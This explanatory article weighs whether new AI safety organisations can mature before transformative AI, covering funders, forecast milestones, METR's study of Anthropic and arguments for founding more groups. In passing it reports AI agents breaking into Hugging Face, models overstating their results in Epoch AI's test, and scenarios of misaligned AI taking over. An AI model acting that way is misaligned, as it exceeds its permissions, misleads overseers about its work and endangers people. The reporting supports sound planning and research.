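# Is there still time to found AI safety organisations before transformative AI?

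## What has to happen before a new organisation matters, and before what date

AI safety aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, either through misuse or because its developers lose control of it. Some of this work happens inside AI companies, and much of the rest happens in small independent organisations, most of them nonprofits. Whether a new organisation can still matter depends on how long it takes to become useful and how much time remains before useful work stops making a difference. Neither has a single value, and the time remaining depends on which event is treated as the deadline.

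### What these organisations do, and who pays for them

AISafety.com's *Map of AI Safety v2* sorts the field into 16 categories, including podcasts and newsletters. For this section, research, model testing, policy, advocacy and training cover most of the field.

OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a research group, to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Staff at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measure what AI agents can do on a computer and, more recently, whether agents might take actions that no human intended. In the autumn of 2026 they spent about 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year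 before, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In policy, the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its forecasts, has written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, defended it on a Lawfare podcast. Advocates take such arguments to politicians and the public. Staff at ControlAI, an advocacy group, briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, according to its *2025 Impact report*. Field-building adds people and organisations to AI safety, partly through training programmes such as MATS, which gives its fellows housing, research supervision, a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing. Of the fellows who finished before 2026, 75% now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

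Donors pay for most of this. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and a projected $1 billion in 2026. Its 2026 estimates for the next largest are perhaps $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and perhaps $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, though many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information. Governments contribute too. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of more than £27 million, to which OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

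More funding may be coming. Stan reported in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

### Four milestones

How much time is left depends on which milestone is the endpoint. Three commonly used milestones come from the AI Futures Project.

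The Automated Coder (AC) milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this precisely with a thought experiment in which an AI system replaces every human coder at a present-day company and gets 5% of the company's computing power. If the work would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, the system is an AC.

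The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding, this requires "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model, a SAR must pass the test for an AC and, using 1% of the company's computing power, match the research taste of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one.

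Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system meets the model's working test if it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

Unlike these, transformative AI (TAI) is defined by what it can do to the world rather than by comparison with workers. It is AI capable enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives as examples AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), or that had doubled the global rate of technological progress. An older definition by Holden Karnofsky, which *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI* repeats, requires an impact as large as that of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Ord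 concedes that his threshold is vague, but he uses it because plans that produce results only after that point are likely to be severely disrupted.

These milestones could arrive close together or years apart. An AC makes experiments quicker to carry out, but someone still has to choose the right ones, and a shortage of computing power limits how many a company can run. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from SAR to superintelligence takes months, while in others progress fizzles and has to wait for more computing power. The timing depends heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, one of the forecasters reported that replacing only that value in Kokotajlo's version of the model with his own lengthened the time from AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead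 and colleagues expected SAR during 2027 but put the chance of TED-AI by the end of that year at only 35–65%, in both cases assuming no deliberate slowdown.

The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. AI academics who answered a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

A group that wants AI companies to adopt a safeguard before they hand their research over to AI has to be useful before SAR, but one that helps governments prepare for mass unemployment probably has longer.

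### The point of no return

These dates all mark, at least roughly, when a system of a certain power exists. A founder instead needs to know when human decisions will stop changing the outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz, who lists several such dates on the blog thezvi, calls this the Point of No Return.

The deadline could arrive before AI holds any political power, and Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* describes three ways this might happen. A company might have contained a superhuman system that nobody knows how to align, while rivals are about to finish and release their own. Weak, narrow systems might have spread through the economy and be earning so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them. Or AI might be good at little except persuasion, but have made public debate so tribal that no government or company will listen to a warning. In that last case, the deadline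 could pass before even the AC milestone is reached.

The deadline for a new organisation to matter may also come late. After a company has trained a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), it can still decide how to use it, and others can try to influence that decision. The intelligence explosion may fizzle. AI companies or governments may also agree to limit the pace, which, as Mowshowitz notes, would lengthen timelines.

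Kokotajlo allows that influence might decline over several years instead of vanishing on one day, which seems more realistic. If so, being too late is a matter of degree, and organisations will run out of time at different dates. An advocacy group runs out of time when legislators have made up their minds, and a research group does when AI companies stop adopting methods from outside. Founders have to work out the date for their own kind of work, because no published forecast gives it directly.

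### Reading a forecast

A timeline here means a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, and a good one spreads probability over many years. The numbers below are invented.

| Years from now | Chance that the milestone arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Year 2 | 25% | 35% |
| Year 3 | 15% | 50% |
| Year 4 | 10% | 60% |
| Years 5–9 | 20% (4% a year) | 80% |
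| Years 10–24 | 10% | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode here is year 2, the single most likely year. The median is the end of year 3, by which point the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The 80% interval runs from the end of year 1 to the end of year 24, leaving out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability.

Someone who holds this forecast could truthfully say "most likely in two years", "about three years" or "anywhere from one year to twenty-four", and each would give listeners a quite different impression. The first, the mode, is the most misleading, because in this example there is only a 35% chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of the most likely year. Real forecasts often have the same lopsided shape, with an early peak and a long tail. Ord found that in a distribution Kokotajlo held before his recent revisions, only 27% of the probability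 fell at or before the peak year. Ord adds that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

### From idea to influence

Time to maturity means the time between the decision to found an organisation and its first output that changes what a company, a government or other researchers do. It includes several overlapping stages.

Founders first have to turn their idea into a plan that covers what the group will do, with whom, how this will lead to the change they want, and what it will cost. WorkStream Nonprofit, a firm that supports new charities, advises founders to find out who already does similar work, because adding a programme to an existing organisation is sometimes more effective than creating a new one (*The phases of the nonprofit lifecycle*).

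The next step is finding co-founders, which can be slow. According to *I started an AI safety research org*, the founder of Formation Research began with a small grant and eight weeks of help from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and was still recruiting a founding team about a year and a half after an early funding application. Incubators exist partly to shorten this search, and they supply co-founders, advice, office space or introductions to funders.

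Even when the field has plenty of money, it can be slow to reach a particular founder. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), a Coefficient Giving grantmaker blamed a shortage of people able to vet projects, and said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter questioned this, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary grantmakers move millions after a month or two of investigation. The grantmaker replied that new staff would spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and then finding a founder to build it, which takes far longer than judging applications. A founder whom a funder has sought out may get through the early stages much faster than one who applies without prior contact.

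Getting charity status in the US can take a few weeks or more than six months. In early 2026 the US tax authority (IRS) decided 80% of full applications within 191 days and 80% of short-form ones within 22. The short form is for groups that have raised less than $50,000, so a well-funded new organisation faces the longer wait. It can avoid that wait through fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity takes on the project and handles its money, contracts and payroll for a percentage of donations. With this kind of help, the founder of Formation Research spent only about 5% of working time on legal matters.

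New staff take time to become productive. Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) points out that employers in most industries expect little from a new hire for the first couple of months and treat that time as an investment. The order of hiring also matters. According to *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations*, founders who are researchers tend to hire for the most visible gap when they most need someone to run the organisation, and end up coordinating everything themselves.

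Even a group with money has to go through all this before it produces anything. Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google researchers set up to combine human and AI oversight of models, had raised $6.5 million by August 2026. Its oversight system and the leaderboard for testing it were still plans, and one of its two founders had not yet joined, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*.

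An organisation counts as mature only once others act on its output. METR's report on Anthropic clearly meets this standard, since Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single reason for their new forecasts. ControlAI's draft bill against superintelligence is harder to judge. A member of the UK parliament introduced it, which shows some influence, but Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law.

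### Comparing the two lengths of time

Let T be the time left before transformative AI and M the time a new organisation takes to mature. The organisation can matter only if M is shorter than T, and it then has T minus M in which to work. Comparing a typical value of T with a typical value of M can make an organisation seem either more or less likely to matter than it is.

Under the invented forecast, with its median of three years, an organisation that will certainly need two years to mature has a 35% chance of being too late for the milestone. One that needs four years has a 40% chance of being in time. Comparing these maturation times only with the median would make the first organisation look safe and the second look hopeless.

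M is uncertain too, and its spread matters even when its average stays put. Suppose that an organisation has an even chance of maturing in one year or in five. The average is three. If it takes one year, the chance of being in time is 90%; if it takes five, the chance is 36%. Together these give 63%, whereas an organisation that always took exactly three years would have 50%. In general one multiplies the probability of each possible M by the probability that T is longer, and adds up the results:

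P(in time) = Σ P(M = m) × P(T > m)

Uncertainty about M does not always help in this way. If powerful AI were almost certain to arrive in year 4, the organisation that always took three years would almost certainly be in time, while the one that might take five would be late half the time. The formula also assumes that M and T are independent, which is doubtful. If AI tools help a new group work faster, they may help most when powerful AI comes early.

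Ord applies a simple version of this calculation to writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have real impact. He forecasts about a 1 in 5 chance that TAI arrives within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He also lists founding an organisation among the actions that are slow to have an effect. But the calculation gives a book that has its effect a month before TAI the same value as one that has had a decade to circulate. This overestimates the value of founding an organisation, because an organisation's value builds up over years of work.

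People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do. Some, including Hobbhahn, want people to found more organisations now, because the field has more capable people than places for them to work. Others would do only work that produces results soon, because results that come after the point of no return achieve nothing. Ord and those who share his view would plan for many possible dates and keep some slow projects going in case there is time for them.

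## When forecasters expect transformative AI

Published forecasts of transformative AI have central dates ranging from 2027 to 2038. Some of that gap comes from forecasters using different milestones, and the rest comes from disagreement about how much AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project publishes unusually detailed forecasts and revises them every few months. Its forecasters moved to later dates in 2025, to earlier ones in the spring and summer of 2026, and to much earlier ones in November 2026.

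### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario for the next few years with specific dates and numbers. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the field. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the company begins using superhuman coders widely in March 2027. These are AIs that can do any coding task its best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply. Coding then no longer limits the pace of research. Later systems take over the research itself, and each generation speeds up work on the next. According to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

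In the scenario, China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety in the race that follows. Machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029, and a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030.

AI 2027 describes a faster timeline than its authors expected. While they were writing it, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, and the other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly, but many readers took the title as a prediction.

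### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo kept moving his forecast later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which the group's later tables equate with TED-AI. His median was 2027 from 2022 until January 2025. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 that August.

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model with the AI Futures Model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its central quantity is effective compute, roughly the computing power that goes into an AI model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need. The forecasting model then simulates how fast a leading company reaches that level, counting the help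 that AI gives to research. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research only modestly before it could do all the coding. November's evidence would be directly relevant to that assumption.

Newspapers reported the change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s for autonomous coding, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Comparing the scenario's date with a median makes the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2028 to "around 2030", according to a post on X cited by The Independent.

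A check on the scenario's early predictions seemed to support the later dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario. The 65% figure averages over categories, and averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%. By July 2026, newer data had also raised the main estimate to about 75%.

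Slower progress lengthens the time from publication to each event in the scenario. Its takeoff spans 2027, so it starts about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

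By April the forecasters were moving the other way. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They relied mostly on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo had estimated that time horizons double every 5.5 months, and he revised this to every four. He had also expected an AC to need 80% reliability on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he reduced the task length to one year. With a doubling every four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about half a year.

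Other researchers also reported signs of faster progress that spring. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not used. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* moved its forecast to earlier dates because several coding models in a row had beaten the author's expectations.

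### The change of method in August 2026

Time horizons have a weakness that more data cannot fix, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, their favourite, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one. If it doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

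months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an AC. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028.

The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave answers that averaged 4x. With that figure, the formula gives September 2027. An earlier METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Using 1.2x gives May 2029. The choice between these two measurements moves the forecast by about 20 months, even if the doubling time stays the same.

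The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly reassuring. After combining them, Kokotajlo had a median of November 2027 for AC, Brendan Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically can. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

Kokotajlo's median for AC thus moved about two years earlier in less than eight months. A founder who started work in January 2026 with his median at the time as a deadline would have lost about two years of planned time before the organisation was eight months old.

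### What METR found at Anthropic

The November change drew heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the 11-week study of the company's internal data. METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on that scale had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had on average between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff said a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

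The number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

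AI is not necessarily the cause of the faster pace. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Even if those ratings were right, research would not move 12 times faster, because experiments still take time and computing power. AI still mostly assists people and does not do the most important parts of model training alone.

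METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months and found no significant ones. Its staff were not confident about this, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they got more detailed information. Mowshowitz quotes that caveat in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems).

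Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. KSL reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions are a reason to widen one's uncertainty in both directions.

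METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the acceleration in AI research was well under way while the AI Futures Project was preparing its August forecast.

### From a speed-up to a date

Five days after METR's study appeared, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast, estimating that AI alone was making research progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is roughly the normal pace of 1 plus 80% of METR's measured gain of 0.9. It is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because it applies to the speed of the research as a whole. The estimate also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although events had been running behind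 the scenario by other measures.

The August model had not predicted anything like this. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several other ways of estimating when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
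| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Levels of automation | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of capability | Each further point on the capability index speeds up software research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software can sustain runaway progress without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
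| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulated futures that match METR's findings count | February 2027 |

The simple methods mostly give dates in the second half of 2027. But most use data from Anthropic, and some rely on its employees' opinions of their own productivity. If the employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the company's recent progress was partly luck, several of these dates will be too early for the same reason.

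The filtered model uses a subset of runs from the AI Futures Model, which simulates many futures with different values for the uncertain inputs. The forecasters kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of these runs reach a SAR by February 2027. They get there sooner than the simple extrapolations partly because automation keeps accelerating the work, and partly because their AI is already a better researcher, having matched an average human researcher's taste by September 2026 in the median case.

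That filter keeps a small and unusual part of the model's original range. The model assigned less than a 4% chance to something that then seemed to happen, so the model or the measurement, or both, may be wrong. The forecasters looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. The filtered date also moves later if the runs must show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that passed the first filter. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their work might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

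The group's shared final judgement is that a SAR will probably arrive during 2027 and that TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of that year. They did not take this forecast directly from any of these results. In August, Kokotajlo had given a SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, so his forecast moved earlier by more than a year. Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, and he now worries that humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. The group used the forecast to call for a pause.

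Some other forecasters give similar dates. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's own data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi. The companies' own dates vary more. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic had earlier predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that prediction testable and argued that it was unlikely to come true.

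### How much research AI can do alone

METR measured how fast a company makes progress when people and AI work together. A SAR has to work without people, so tests of AI working alone are more directly relevant to whether a SAR is close.

Epoch AI ran such a test in October 2026 and described it in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results show little about whether they could have invented it.

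This is hard to reconcile with the filtered model, in which AI had matched the taste of an average researcher by September, but it does not refute that model. Epoch AI tested only one problem, and most human researchers would not have invented the method either. Anthropic's internal models may also be better than the ones Epoch AI tested. Still, inventing a method resembles what a SAR must do much more closely than the well-specified tasks in METR's main measurement do.

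*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers everyday work at OpenAI. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

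These numbers can be read either way. The success rate doubled in seven months, and if it kept doubling at that pace it would approach 100% by the summer of 2027, though growth would have to slow near the top. But the tasks were chosen by people and take half a day at most, and in October agents still failed on more than half of them. A company cannot dismiss its researchers on that basis, but it can get a great deal of help from agents, which is consistent with METR's finding that most of the acceleration comes from assistance.

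### Reasons to expect later dates

Mowshowitz accepts that progress is accelerating and disagrees mainly about how much November's evidence should change forecasts. On November 18 he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's study. Forecasters who had taken the companies' statements seriously therefore had less to revise in November, and he worries that some of the others are now revising too much. He adds that in an exponential process, small differences in the rate of acceleration can produce large differences in the date.

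Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind in the other direction. He first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but on November 22 he argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that people were reading too much into them. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, which bears on when a SAR arrives. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a SAR to an AI that beats experts in virtually every field (TED-AI). They think this step needs data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. The AI Futures Model assumes this step only takes more AI research, so any evidence of faster research also brings its TED-AI date closer. METR's evidence gives no reason to prefer that assumption to the sceptics' view.

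He also suspects that companies used more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but companies also use a lot of it to try out ideas. If extra experiments explain much of the acceleration, it depends more on how many chips a company can buy and less on AI improving AI, so it would not reinforce itself in the same way.

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts the benchmarks themselves, because they favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, whereas most real work is messier. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasters' curves with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time horizons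 would imply, and the gap was widening. This is probably the best evidence the sceptics have, because it comes from real work at a leading company. But METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, and Naam uses hardly any data from there.

His earlier guest post, Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued, according to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. That was in September, and METR's study has since provided such a sign. His argument from diminishing returns still stands. If each further improvement takes more research effort than the last, AI has to get better quickly just to keep the pace steady. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find the same pattern in spending, with each unit of progress costing more even as progress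 has sped up. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence and a great many attempts took AI from failing at simple addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Whether the comparison holds depends on the resources each attempt takes, and a failed training run can use much more computing power than a failed proof.

FutureSearch contributed forecasts to *AI 2027* but expected slower progress. In FutureSearch (2025), it argued that experiments can take weeks or months, companies may put consumer revenue first, and governments are likely to intervene. A year later, it conceded that much of the scenario now looked uncomfortably close to events, including a fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon and a model that had become a capable hacker without being trained as one. But it moved its median for superhuman coders only one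 year earlier, from 2032 to 2031. In July 2026, Ord gave a median of 2038, with a far wider spread of dates than the AI Futures Project's.

Neither of these two forecasters had seen METR's study when they gave their dates, so their forecasts are weaker evidence about 2027 than statements made after it. The table lists the date and subject of each forecaster's statement.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
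|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | Median 2031 |
| July 2026 | Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AC | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| November 10, 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| November 10, 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% by the end of 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
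| November 18, 2026 | Mowshowitz, on thezvi | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| November 22, 2026 | Tadepalli | TED-AI | Unlikely by the end of 2027 |

Part of the apparent conflict arises because the forecasts concern different milestones. A SAR could arrive in 2027 and TED-AI several years later, which is roughly what Tadepalli's first argument allows for. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project may disagree about SAR by only 10 or 20 percentage points. On either view, a founder whose work has to matter before companies hand over their research to AI should treat 2027 as a serious possibility.

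### What 2027 could show

The filtered model gives the earliest date, with half of its runs reaching a SAR by February 2027. If Anthropic's researchers are still choosing most of the company's experiments that summer, the model will have lost much of its support. The simple extrapolation of research taste would come into doubt if there were still no SAR by about September. The labour uplift forecast is for mid-2028, so it could still be right if 2027 passes without one.

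A second study like METR's would be informative sooner. If AI is speeding up its own development, the speed-up should grow, perhaps from two times the old pace to three or four. If it stayed at two, that would fit the simple extrapolations better than the filtered model. If it fell back towards 1.4, or if other companies showed no acceleration, then some of what METR saw was probably noise or a peculiarity of Anthropic's benchmarks. Public models will not settle this because, as Mowshowitz points out, one could still argue from them alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The recent internal models make that explanation hard to maintain.

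Testing Tadepalli's explanation would require companies to disclose how much computing power they use for experiments. If progress slows when that use levels off, his explanation was right. OpenAI's task figures are relevant to Naam's argument because a SAR would need agents that finish research projects lasting weeks or months. Success on half-day tasks should therefore approach 100% well before a SAR arrives, and a rate still near 50% in the autumn would make a SAR in 2027 very hard to believe. New versions of Epoch AI's test, built around methods too recent for the models to know, would show whether AI can come up with ideas in addition to carrying them out.

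All the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If these companies do slow down, 2027 could pass without a SAR and the forecast would remain untested. The dispute over the step from SAR to TED-AI will last even longer, because the decisive evidence will come only after a company has a SAR. For many organisations that could be founded today, that evidence will come too late to help decide whether to found them.

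## The case for founding more organisations now

In September 2023, Marius Hobbhahn called for many more AI safety organisations in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He was planning for transformative AI by 2033 or a little earlier. He had just started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and he admitted that this biased him. Others have since made similar arguments, although many forecasters now expect much less time before transformative AI arrives.

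### Hobbhahn's premises

Hobbhahn accepted that people should normally join an existing organisation, learn from its senior staff and help it grow. Starting a new one is hard, and it may run out of money or fail to attract good people. He thought AI safety was an exception because so many capable people could not get into the field.

He estimated that Apollo's first hiring round attracted enough good applicants to staff a handful of new organisations. Training programmes were also rejecting people he thought could contribute. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure counts people who could do useful work within a month of starting, and the higher one adds those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring.

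He acknowledged that he had no solid method for this estimate. Rejections are a poor basis for one, because a good applicant who tries six organisations can be counted as a rejected candidate six times. One reader also asked why salaries were so high if the pool was so large. Salaries are probably high because safety organisations compete with AI companies for the same engineers, which would mean the applicants exist but are expensive.

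His next premise is that existing organisations could not grow fast enough to take in these people. A reader who had preferred expanding existing groups came to agree after talking to those groups' staff. Large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes can damage the reputation of the rest.

Finally, Hobbhahn argued that little is lost when an organisation fails, because most of its staff would not otherwise have worked on AI safety and they could take their new skills elsewhere. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000–300,000 per person for about a year, so one failure would cost at most $1.5 million.

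That sum leaves out grantmakers' time. In a comment on the essay, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported being the only person there who worked mainly on technical safety grants. New organisations, especially those with young founders, often brought complications that other grants did not, so the funder set a higher bar for them. Grantmakers were still scarce in 2026. A failed organisation therefore takes up grantmakers' time that another founder needed, and Hobbhahn's premise holds only if funders can make small grants without much investigation.

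### The growth arithmetic

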